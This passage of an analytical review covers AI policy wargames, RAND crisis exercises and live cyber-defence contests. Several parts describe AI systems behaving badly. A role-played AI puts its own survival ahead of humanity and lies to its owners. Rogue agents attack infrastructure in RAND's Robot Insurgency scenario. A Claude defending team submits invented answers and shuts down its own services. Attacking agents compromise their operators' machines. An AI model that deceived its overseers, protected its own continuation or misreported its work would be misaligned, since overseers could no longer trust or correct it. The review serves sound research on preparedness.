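In 2019 the designers made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts. They wanted players to see that progress might be quicker than they had expected, and a short timeline also kept the world's politics recognisable. This is reasonable in a teaching game, but over four turns a government takes only eight policy actions in eight years, and those have to cover elections and Taiwan as well as AI. Real governments are slow, but they can take more than one action a year.

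Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that government policy was usually reactive and that stability had often fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. They also say they built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. The finding therefore shows that players seldom overcame a handicap built into the game, but it is weak evidence that the handicap exists in reality.

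The choice of games also matters for the study's finding that players on government teams struggled to invent effective regulations. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on newer research into how governments could regulate the most advanced AI. The study leaves out every game that used it, so those players did not have the tree.

The designers have a good reply on the pace of the technology. To their "chagrin", real progress up to 2024 was closer to the game's accelerated schedule than they had expected. This supports the technology tree but not the separate assumption about how fast governments could act.

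### The scoring

In a footnote, Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game "implicitly zero sum", meaning one team's gain is another's loss. The label is a little loose because an unsafe system makes everybody lose, but the teams have victory conditions, and a team gets no credit when a rival deploys a safe system and treats everyone well.

This could explain much of the refusal to delay. Suppose a team's system has a 70% chance of being safe, and one more turn of work would raise that to 90%. If the team waits, there is a 50% chance that a rival deploys first, with a system that is also 70% safe. If the team's own safe success is worth 100 and every other outcome is worth nothing, deploying now has an expected value of 70 and waiting only 45. If only the scoring changes, so that a rival's safe success is worth 80, waiting is worth 45 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 80 = 73, and the team should wait.

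One of the American players in the game with the broken pact wrote afterwards that another team's victory would have been better than everyone losing. During play, though, acting on that thought had seemed like spoiling a competitive game. The player wished for a version that all the teams could win together.

The last turn causes a similar problem. A real company can postpone a release for six months and still release its system afterwards, but a team that waits on the final turn may never get another chance. The theory of repeated games predicts that cooperation will be hardest to maintain when players know which turn is the last, and the facilitators saw most of the broken agreements and attacks on that turn. Racing and attacking might be less common if players did not know when the game would end.

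Victory conditions can also put a team past the first-strike threshold before play begins.

### The facilitator's rulings

Because players can propose anything, the facilitator's beliefs about politics constantly affect the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that nationalising AI companies was easier in China than in the United States and that this often helped China. But when an American team tried it, the facilitator could require extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. These rulings may well be realistic, but they mean that the difference between the two countries was largely an assumption, and the players mostly discovered its consequences.

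Facilitators also sometimes differed on how to resolve a nationalisation or judge the safety of an advanced system. The safety judgement can decide whether humanity survives in the game, so two groups that played identically could have had opposite endings.

The study recommends that governments examine nationalisation early and prepare the legal options, partly because nationalisation backed by international agreements gave teams the best chance of success in the games. A reader who doubts the facilitators' rulings on nationalisation has little reason to accept that advice based on the games.

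### Players who imitate foreign leaders

Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe and one in Singapore. The other eight were fully remote. The players representing the Chinese government were therefore mostly Westerners, and many were less comfortable in that role than playing Western leaders. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that it is unclear whether players who felt confident were more accurate. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one after an election, although they had watched both kinds for years.

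The study describes China as fairly rational and consistent about reducing catastrophic risk, and usually more predictable than the United States. This finding reflects how mostly Western players imagined Chinese officials, though it may also be true of the real China. The players did not all imagine those officials the same way. The player who secretly built up cyber power had asked for the role to outmanoeuvre opponents who were likely to be trusting.

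Most players also came from groups concerned with AI. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Officials like those RAND invites to its crisis exercises did not make up a large share of the players.

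This could push the results in either direction. People who fear unsafe AI should be more willing than an ordinary executive to delay a risky system, so it seems worrying that they never did. But players who had read for years that companies will cut corners may have acted recklessly because they expected a real executive to do so. The debriefs could have helped separate these explanations, but the study does not report each player's reasons.

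### The case for the method

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses in their limitations section. They note that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that the players tended to be young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. They also say that start-ups have too small a part in the game. The designers chose Microsoft as a team because of its 2019 investment in OpenAI, and did not foresee how large a role OpenAI would play.

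They defend the game as primarily a teaching tool whose open rules also make it useful for exploring plausible futures. They think expert players make the moves more realistic. They also argue that four teams can produce a believable story because so few organisations have real influence over advanced AI. When they added other actors in the early free-form games, those actors had few moves available and rarely changed the outcome.

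This is a convincing defence of an exploratory game. Planners can now think about sequences they could easily have missed, such as a late theft that puts two rivals level or a safe system that frightens a rival into attacking. The defence is less convincing for claims about how often such events would happen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask other teams to build their own games so that people can compare the results, and one group already runs a quite different exercise.

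### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Its tabletop exercise is set in a similar world. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an afternoon session with about a dozen people, playing roles that included a US president, a chief of staff and one person representing everyone who works on AI safety. Each round lasts 30 minutes and covers a few months. AI improves at the pace the scenario forecasts, regardless of what the players do to each other.

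The largest difference from Intelligence Rising is that somebody plays the AI. Steven Adler, who had that role, rolled dice at the start to determine the AI's values and got a system that was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll at the end determines whether the AI is safe, whereas here a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, can lie to its owners and bargain with other players for hours before anyone finds out. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than a human player could, so the exercise may understate the AI's planning ability.

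The endings also differ. Several teams often finish together in Intelligence Rising, whereas many of the AI Futures Project's games end with one person taking over the world, according to the episode description of *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*. The difference may come from the games' technical assumptions, which neither exercise tests. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead grows quickly, but if rivals can steal or copy each discovery, the lead disappears.

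The exercise also does not independently support the scenario. The games now follow the pace of *AI 2027*, and a summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum lists wargames among the things that informed the scenario.

Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes an adaptation of the exercise, played in Warsaw in September 2025. Nineteen leaders of the animal welfare movement played four rounds in three hours to test campaigning strategies, but a short-lived pause on AI collapsed and the game ended with the United States and China close to a world war. The organisers say that all their runs moved towards a conflict between the two powers. Similar endings with a different kind of player might suggest that the result is robust, but they might equally come from the design, which kept the same basic structure and gave players plenty of opportunity to act on the AI race.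 Sentient Futures says that next time it would force more of the moves to be about animals.

### One easy win and one easy loss

A participant who played two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise reported opposite results. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent power, the American government and the companies behaved more or less as the organisers expect, and the AIs won easily.

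The participant attributes this to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more allies. When it proposed a pause in the first game, China's alternative was to lose the race, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In the second game, China sought the pause, and the Americans could refuse and keep winning.

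This mechanism is believable, and a single game is enough to reveal it. It suggests that anyone who proposes a treaty needs to consider what the weaker power can offer a leader that does not share its fears. But the two runs cannot show that the identity of the cautious country caused the difference. If it had no effect and humans won half of all games, a win in the first version and a loss in the second would still occur one time in four.

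Other things may also have changed between the runs. The AI's goals are drawn at random, and in the second game they included a strong desire for power. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. The AIs also became highly persuasive early on and influenced the leaders they advised, though the participant doubted that real systems would be quite so persuasive. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to negotiate. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, which might have got it a deal.

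Repeating the games would help. If the organisers ran each version ten times and humans won eight games of one version and two of the other, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. The organisers would also need to assign players at random and draw the AI's goals the same way each time.

The AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario with a similar pause, in which the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The organisers call this "a recommendation, not a prediction". The easy win in the game is consistent with their recommendation, but it offers little evidence that governments would follow it, because the American government in the game wanted a pause from the start.

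The organisers also want to put the exercise online, and in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* they say they hope millions of people will eventually play. Language models would take the other roles, so nobody would have to run each session. This would make it easier to repeat a game with one rule changed, although the player's rivals would no longer be human. For now, outsiders would struggle to repeat the original. One person who offered to help build the online version found almost nothing about the game's mechanics in the published summary and asked whether a full description existed. Sentient Futures has released its scenario, role cards and instructions, so another group could rerun the animal welfare version and see whether it ends in war again.

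## Crisis exercises with government officials

Officials were only a small share of the players in Intelligence Rising. RAND, an American research institute, designed its "Day After AGI" exercises with officials in mind. In the national security sessions, players discuss a crisis caused by advanced AI while acting as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where cabinet members work out what to recommend to the president.

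RAND expects governments to deal with AGI mostly after something has gone wrong. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI's possible effects are too large and too uncertain for the US government to handle mainly through policies made in advance. RAND therefore uses the exercises to find out what people in a crisis would wish they had prepared.

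### A two-hour cabinet meeting

Each exercise lasts two hours, and the 10 to 16 players need no preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the players and answers their questions. The players then discuss their objectives and the courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drafted, and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn, the expert returns with more news, usually bad, and the players repeat the same steps. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to find actions that could have prevented it.

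The role-play is light, so a player acting as treasury secretary should argue for the Treasury's interests but need not imitate anyone who has held the job. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts then compare the notes from several groups that faced the same scenario. They look for the judgements that decided the argument and for the capabilities and ready-made plans, or "playbooks", that players found they lacked.

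RAND first used the format to study nuclear proliferation, before the current interest in AGI. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later version about attacks on computer networks, in which Iran and the United States clashed over a threat to Saudi Arabia. RAND ran that version six times, revising it along the way. By October 2025 the AGI series had reached 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven of RAND. That is about 13 or 14 players a session if each session lasted two hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a page about the series, now reports hundreds of simulations. In May 2026 the conference centre Sunnylands hosted a retreat in California where senior officials from six federal agencies met congressional staff and leaders of AI laboratories. The programme included a "cyber surprise" exercise.

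Some of the games have little to do with conflict. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly.

### Two Moonshots

Of these exercises, Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, bears most directly on arms races. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it says amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

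Players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted the government to be able to assess domestic and foreign AI capabilities for itself. They also debated what was holding American companies back, and often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

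The players disagreed about what the United States should do about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Those who worried more about safety would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

The two camps in effect disagreed about the size of the shared cost in the two-by-two game that Abraham and colleagues describe. Even when that cost is large, holding back makes sense for a country only if it trusts its rival to do the same. The players who wanted an understanding with Beijing therefore needed to know how likely it was to keep to one, but the players were all American and could only guess.

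Players also disagreed about how much time was left before AGI, because their estimates depended on how they defined the term, which has no agreed definition. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. A disagreement over the definition of AGI could therefore determine whether a government spent weeks or hours on a dangerous decision.

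Some options would have helped American AI but made the relationship with China less stable, and how seriously players took these options varied with how valuable they thought it was to reach AGI first. Predd and colleagues say this belief motivated the recommendations. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who already distrusts Beijing may readily believe that the race is winner-take-all. All the players received the same briefing, so the sessions cannot separate the two explanations. RAND could test them by telling half of the groups that an AGI lead would last only a few months, much as CSIS varied the intelligence estimate in its 2023 experiment.

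### An attack without a known attacker

Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from the spring of 2025, opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attacker has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and other countries report similar attacks. American intelligence agencies do not know who is responsible.

Smith and colleagues found that players' responses depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the AI spread. The government could not easily mobilise against China while asking for its help.

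Suppose, to simplify, that only China or a rogue AI could have done it, and that the possible responses have these values:

| Response | If China attacked | If a rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 60 | −80 |
| Work with China to lock down networks | −40 | 70 |
| Only strengthen American defences | 30 | 30 |

Mobilising is the best choice if the chance that China is guilty exceeds about 79%, and working with China is best if that chance is below about 36%. Between those figures, the government should strengthen its defences and wait. The players didn't do this calculation, but they similarly looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military command networks, isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

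Players in all four groups also feared another attack, and said that not knowing whether one was coming would push them towards more aggressive responses. Suppose that, in the example, further attacks would lower the value of waiting from 30 to −10. Waiting is then never the best choice, and the government should mobilise once it thinks China is more than 60% likely to be guilty, even though there could be as much as a 40% chance that it has blamed the wrong party. An attack that nobody can trace, combined with fear of another, could therefore lead to war even if China had no AI weapon.

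In every group, several players wanted the government to invest in tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly, and they wanted to be able to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Better tracing would help only if leaders believed the results, and they might not if the analysis came from a system whose reasoning nobody in the room could check.

A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown. All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the chaos.

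Most of what the players wanted would have had to exist before the crisis. All four groups wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a back channel to Beijing that officials had already used and knew how to reopen. The backups resemble what Frelinger and Mueller propose in their strategy for riding out the AGI race. Players also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines selectively, but did not know which machines were vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down. Many of these machines are imported, and private companies own and run them. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks everyone planned to use to coordinate the response.

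### A pandemic and a race for weapons

In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises ten exercises with 119 participants.

Players disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or just added to it, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. The two questions are connected. If AI mainly helps people who already have laboratory skills, intelligence agencies can try to watch a fairly small number of suspects. If it lets beginners make a weapon, there are too many people to watch, and restricting the models looks more sensible. Players recognised that restrictions might also hold back useful science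 and business.

They also debated which actions should trigger escalation and how to deter them. The scenario makes this hard because a threat of retaliation cannot deter an accident. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the top capability, which would be useful no matter who released the virus or why. The Robot Insurgency groups gave the same kind of answer when they could not identify their attacker.

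### Exercises in Europe and Canada

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet facing a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large numbers of cyberattacks. The players' own government had funded its developer. In the second turn, another company released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone could download and run this model, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

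These officials spent much of their time on questions that a US–China scenario does not raise. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a company the state had promoted as a strategic asset. The government also had no reliable way to evaluate the model, so it depended on the developer's account of the risks. Players suggested using public funding and contracts to obtain more information. They also argued about when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. This took up time they needed for responding, so they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. They debated whether to share threat intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

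The American players' focus on beating China and the European players' focus on supervising companies may partly reflect the scenarios RAND gave them. The Americans faced a Chinese AGI programme, while the Europeans faced criminals and a subsidised company. Running Two Moonshots in Berlin and the FlowGPT scenario in Washington would show how much of the contrast comes from the officials.

A Canadian exercise put more weight on international agreements. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five versions of the year 2030. In the first, AI has barely improved. In the second, it is much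 better but short of AGI, and society depends on it in fragile ways. The other three involve superintelligence: several systems under human control, one system under human control, or at least one system that nobody controls.

The contrast with Washington is clearest in the scenario with a single controllable system. Two Moonshots was about what could go wrong for the United States if China got to AGI before an American company did. Cass-Beggs and da Mota associate sole control of superintelligence with a risk of global tyranny, whichever country or company has it. This view may come naturally to a country that does not expect to win the race. They recommend cooperation between rival powers in all three superintelligence scenarios, and want to stop anyone from building AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. If the United States and China are unwilling, they think other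 governments should prepare agreements that the two could join later.

In one proposal, Cass-Beggs and da Mota modify the threat of sabotage on which Hendrycks and colleagues base deterrence. They suggest that the leading powers consider protocols to keep sabotage and retaliation "scaled and predictable", so that neither side is surprised into a larger conflict. Such protocols might make the lower levels of escalation safer, but they could also make sabotage more common, because a state that knows the likely retaliation may decide to accept it.

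The workshop's recommendations are weaker evidence of what officials think than they might seem. The organisers sent participants a background paper beforehand, and the published summary draws on that paper and other literature as well as the discussion. Not every participant necessarily agreed with the summary. Participants discussed possible futures but made no moves in them, so the workshop was not a wargame.

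### Nobody plays the other side

RAND's exercises are also borderline cases. Smith and colleagues don't describe any team that plays China, the terrorists or the AI, or any adjudication of the players' recommendations. The designers write both turns in advance.

If a group responded to the attack on Los Angeles by mobilising against China, real Chinese leaders would see ships and aircraft moving and have to decide what that meant. They might disperse their own missiles, or deny the attack and offer to help. In the exercise, an expert instead announces a week later that a rogue AI was responsible. The players can regret their decision, but they never have to deal with the crisis it would have caused. The exercise therefore cannot reproduce the spiral of mutual fear that is central to crisis stability, however alarmed the players become.

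For the same reason, the exercises cannot test the players' more hopeful ideas. All four Robot Insurgency groups thought cooperation with Beijing would be vital, but nobody played China, so nobody could refuse, ask for something in return or suspect a trick. In Intelligence Rising, which had a China player, agreements were rare and at least one party was usually breaking them.

RAND chose this design so that busy people could join without preparation and so that it could repeat the exercise with many different audiences. A fixed script also means that every group faces roughly the same events. But RAND could add an opponent without making the sessions longer. A second group could play the Chinese leadership in another room, and the facilitators could carry each group's decisions to the other between turns.

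In the July 2026 exercise behind CSIS's *Red Kraken*, by contrast, members of Congress played the US government and an AI agent played the Chinese government. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* that the lawmakers weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. CSIS wants Congress to fund more such games because properly trained agents could try out many Chinese, Russian or Iranian campaigns and expose planners' assumptions. Unlike a script, an agent can react to what players do, but it may not react as Chinese leaders would.

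### Who took part and what they agreed on

The exercises do provide good evidence about gaps in preparation. An invented crisis can still reveal that a former deputy secretary does not know who could order a shutdown of self-driving cars. The strength of this evidence depends on who was speaking. Of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency, seven were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. If an analyst has never heard of a shutdown plan, that is weak evidence that the government lacks one, particularly if the plan would be secret.

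The mix of officials and analysts also varied widely. The third session had one official and 11 analysts, while the fourth had 11 officials and no analysts. Comparing these two sessions could have given some evidence of whether government experience changes how people respond to the crisis, although one session of each kind would not settle it. Smith and colleagues instead pool all four sessions.

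The reports show how many sessions a subject came up in, but not how many players supported each proposal. A proposal that nine players supported can therefore look the same as one that two players raised and the rest ignored. Agreement across the sessions could also arise by chance. If only half of all such groups would ask for a back channel to Beijing, four groups in a row would still do so one time in 16.

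The scenario itself prompted some of the findings. In its first turn, players discuss how to respond to an attack without knowing who carried it out, while the government considers shutting down digital systems. Unsurprisingly, every group then discussed attribution and shutdowns. Players also had no budget, so they could ask for backup systems, tracing tools and new plans without saying which they would give up. RAND made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action between sessions, which probably improved the discussion but makes the groups harder to compare.

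A set of cyberattack exercises from a CSIS report, reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025), came closer to a comparison. Senior experts from government, industry and research acted as a mock Principals Committee. The organisers varied the severity of the attack, the international situation and the certainty about who was responsible, but they changed these together. If one group retaliated and another did not, the cause could have been the number of deaths, the quality of the evidence or the identity of the adversary.

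Girven writes that RAND's aim is "not prediction but preparedness", and much of this criticism matters less by that standard. A government can learn that it needs a secure telephone line without knowing how likely a robot insurgency is. But Girven also calls the sessions a growing empirical base and hopes to learn how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. Learning that would require running sessions with technology moving at different speeds and having a way to score the decisions.

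Preparedness also depends on choosing the right crises to prepare for. *The Day After 2* (Lawson 2026) argues that "day after" exercises have been persuasive fiction about cyberattacks since the 1990s. They treat catastrophe as inevitable and assume that the public will panic, and journalists then report the scenario as evidence of the threat. Lawson mainly criticizes AI companies that rehearse disasters while lobbying Congress, and he accepts that planning is worthwhile. His point about panic still applies to Robot Insurgency, where two groups worried about how to prevent panic. Officials who expect panic may withhold information that people could use to protect themselves. RAND's scenario also assumes that AI agents can break into systems all over the world, an ability that researchers can measure in live contests.

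Smith and colleagues planned to run Robot Insurgency again with changes, such as giving players a tool that quickly traces the attack. If RAND gave the tool to only some groups, chosen at random, it could test whether better attribution makes players less likely to mobilise against China.

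## Live contests between attackers and defenders of computer systems

In a live cyber contest, the red team attacks working software or networks while the blue team defends them. The organisers record which machines the attackers entered and which services stayed up, whereas in a discussion game such as RAND's Cyber Surprise, somebody has to judge whether an intrusion would have succeeded.

Organisers still influence the result, because they build the network, choose its flaws and decide how many points a team loses for an hour without email. But they don't have to guess what an AI system can do, so contests offer some of the strongest evidence on whether AI strengthens or weakens defensive stability.

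### Repairing planted flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge tested defence without an attacker. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025, and seven of the 42 teams reached the final. Each finalist had built a system to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The organisers had planted new flaws in real programs. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and that each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. A repair earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, but late submissions earned half as much.

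DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs for them. Teams submitted repairs in an average of 45 minutes.

These totals count a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it, so a defender running only one would have missed more. The reported cost of about $152 per task is also easy to misread, because a successful task could be as small as judging whether a bug report was valid. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports total spending of $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw repaired. That overstates the cost to a single user, because seven teams did the same work in parallel.

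Zhang and colleagues found that basic tools could solve about half of the challenges. A system that reliably applied only those tools would have finished in the top three. Much of the ranking depended on reliability. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, mostly because the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through.

Many repairs were also wrong. When Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler AI repair tools on the same flaws, human reviewers rejected 38% and 46% of the repairs that had passed every automatic check. About four in five repairs from each of the two best finalists were correct, but fewer than a third were correct for two others. A bad repair may be worse than none if it stops the visible crash without fixing the flaw and people then assume the problem is solved.

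After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists more prize money to examine important software in actual use. By March 2026 they had used their systems to find 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Locked Shields

Locked Shields, which NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn has held every year since 2010, has a live attacker. Most teams connect from their own countries. The April 2026 edition involved more than 4,000 people from 41 nations, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). The defenders, called blue teams, protected systems ranging from a power grid to air defence, and the organisers added an election system, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). AWS (2026), a sponsor, counted 16 blue teams and more than 8,000 attacks. A joint team from Latvia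 and Singapore won, according to LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026).

The Locked Shields ranking compares defenders with one another, so it can't show whether defence beat attack. If every blue team had lost half its network, one of them would still have come first. Scores are also hard to compare across years. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) reports that the organisers redesigned the scoring that year to reward collaboration and resilience, so a team could have scored better than the year before without defending any better. The exercise is good practice for allies who may have to keep a country running together, but it is weak evidence about how AI affects the balance between attack and defence.

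### AI on both sides

In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American student contest, teams of eight take charge of a company network and keep its website and email running while professionals attack it. The students must also do ordinary office work, such as documenting security policies, as Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense* explains. In 2026 both sides used AI agents, and the AI company Anthropic entered a defending team made up entirely of its Claude models.

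The Claude team came tenth of 28 in a qualifying round in 2025, though Anthropic notes that the attackers went easier on it than on the humans. At the western regional final in March 2026, it used 30 to 40 agents and came fifth of nine. At the national final in April, it had up to 32 agents and came seventh of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).

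*Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026), written by one of the regional attackers, reports that the Claude team seemed to complete more office tasks than all the other teams combined, but the judges found over half of its answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete. After the attackers sent a message hinting that they had tampered with the team's services, it started shutting those services down. The attackers' agents also made mistakes at the national final, where one installed malicious software on its own operator's laptop and another broke into a blue team's machine while its operator was out at lunch.

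These results show that the Claude team defended less well than the best students. They don't show which side gained more from AI, because both sides had it. To find that out, organisers would have to run the same contest with AI for neither side, only the attackers, only the defenders, and both. qweary reports more than 30 successful attacks on the first day, compared with five to ten per event before using AI. But qweary built the AI system, and this network had nearly twice as many services to attack as earlier ones that year.

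In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between two teams of AI agents to compare attack and defence under the same conditions. Both teams used the model Claude Sonnet 4, and each had 15 minutes to defend one machine and attack an identical one. Across the 46 team performances, the defending agent repaired at least one flaw 54.3% of the time, and the attacking agent broke into the other team's machine 28.3% of the time. The defenders' lead disappeared under stricter definitions of success. They repaired a flaw without any loss of service 23.9% of the time, and did so while also suffering no intrusion 15.2% of the time. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' success rate.

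Balassone and colleagues think this challenges the claim that AI favours attackers. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a sample this small could easily hide a real difference. The percentages also imply that 33 of the 46 machines were not broken into, but the defending agent had repaired a flaw and kept everything running on only seven of them. The other 26 lacked a full defence and seem to have stayed safe largely because the attacking agent wasn't good enough.

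Attacking agents have improved greatly since then. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models against simulated company networks, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The testers had switched off its safeguards, a setup error gave it a head start, and no security team was trying to stop it. Nobody has yet shown how well skilled defenders with equally recent models would have done.

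### The exposure window

Repairing a flaw in a program protects only the users who install the repair. The exposure window is the time from when an attacker discovers a flaw until the repair is installed everywhere. Suppose a program used in power stations has a flaw, and its maker finds the flaw before any attacker does. The table counts days from the program's release.

| Event | Without AI | Discovery and repair ten times faster | Installation ten times faster too |
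|---|---|---|---|
| Maker finds the flaw | Day 50 | Day 5 | Day 5 |
| Maker finishes the repair | Day 60 | Day 6 | Day 6 |
| Attacker finds the flaw | Day 90 | Day 9 | Day 9 |
| Last power station installs the repair | Day 100 | Day 46 | Day 10 |
| Exposure window | 10 days | 37 days | 1 day |

In the second case, AI speeds up both sides equally and the maker still finds the flaw first, but the attacker has almost four times as long to use it. This is because the maker's head start shrinks from 40 days to four, while the power stations still take 40 days to install the repair.

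Faster discovery can help defenders. If the attacker finds a flaw on day 50 and the maker finds it on day 90, the window for attack lasts 90 days without AI, but 45 days if AI makes discovery and repair ten times faster. The effect depends on who usually finds flaws first and on how many flaws AI uncovers, because operators with hundreds of repairs to install may take longer to install each one.

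The AI Cyber Challenge measured discovery and repair, which are no longer the slow steps in the second case. Cutting the repair time in that case from a day to 45 minutes would shorten the window from 37 days to about 36. Faster installation would help far more, but it is risky. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) notes that defenders act on the live systems they are protecting, so a bad repair can cause the outage they were trying to prevent. An attacker can try again after a failure, and knows at once when an attempt has worked. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chismon therefore expects AI to help attackers more for now. The contests support this argument. The defenders in Balassone and colleagues' study lost their lead once they had to keep services running, and the Claude team shut down its own services.

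The window also lasts until the last power station has installed the repair. If most install it within a week, an attacker who wants to black out a whole country has few targets left, but an attacker who will settle for any power station may still find one without the repair.

### What attackers are doing outside the contests

The NCSC reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were faster and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools were noisy enough to detect easily. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks the agency had seen.

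Software makers were by then repairing flaws remarkably fast. The maintainers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in October alone. Yet *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November experts had still not seen a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws. This would make sense if attackers are mostly getting in through old mistakes, such as a forgotten access key. No software update fixes a forgotten key, so the system stays exposed until somebody notices the key.

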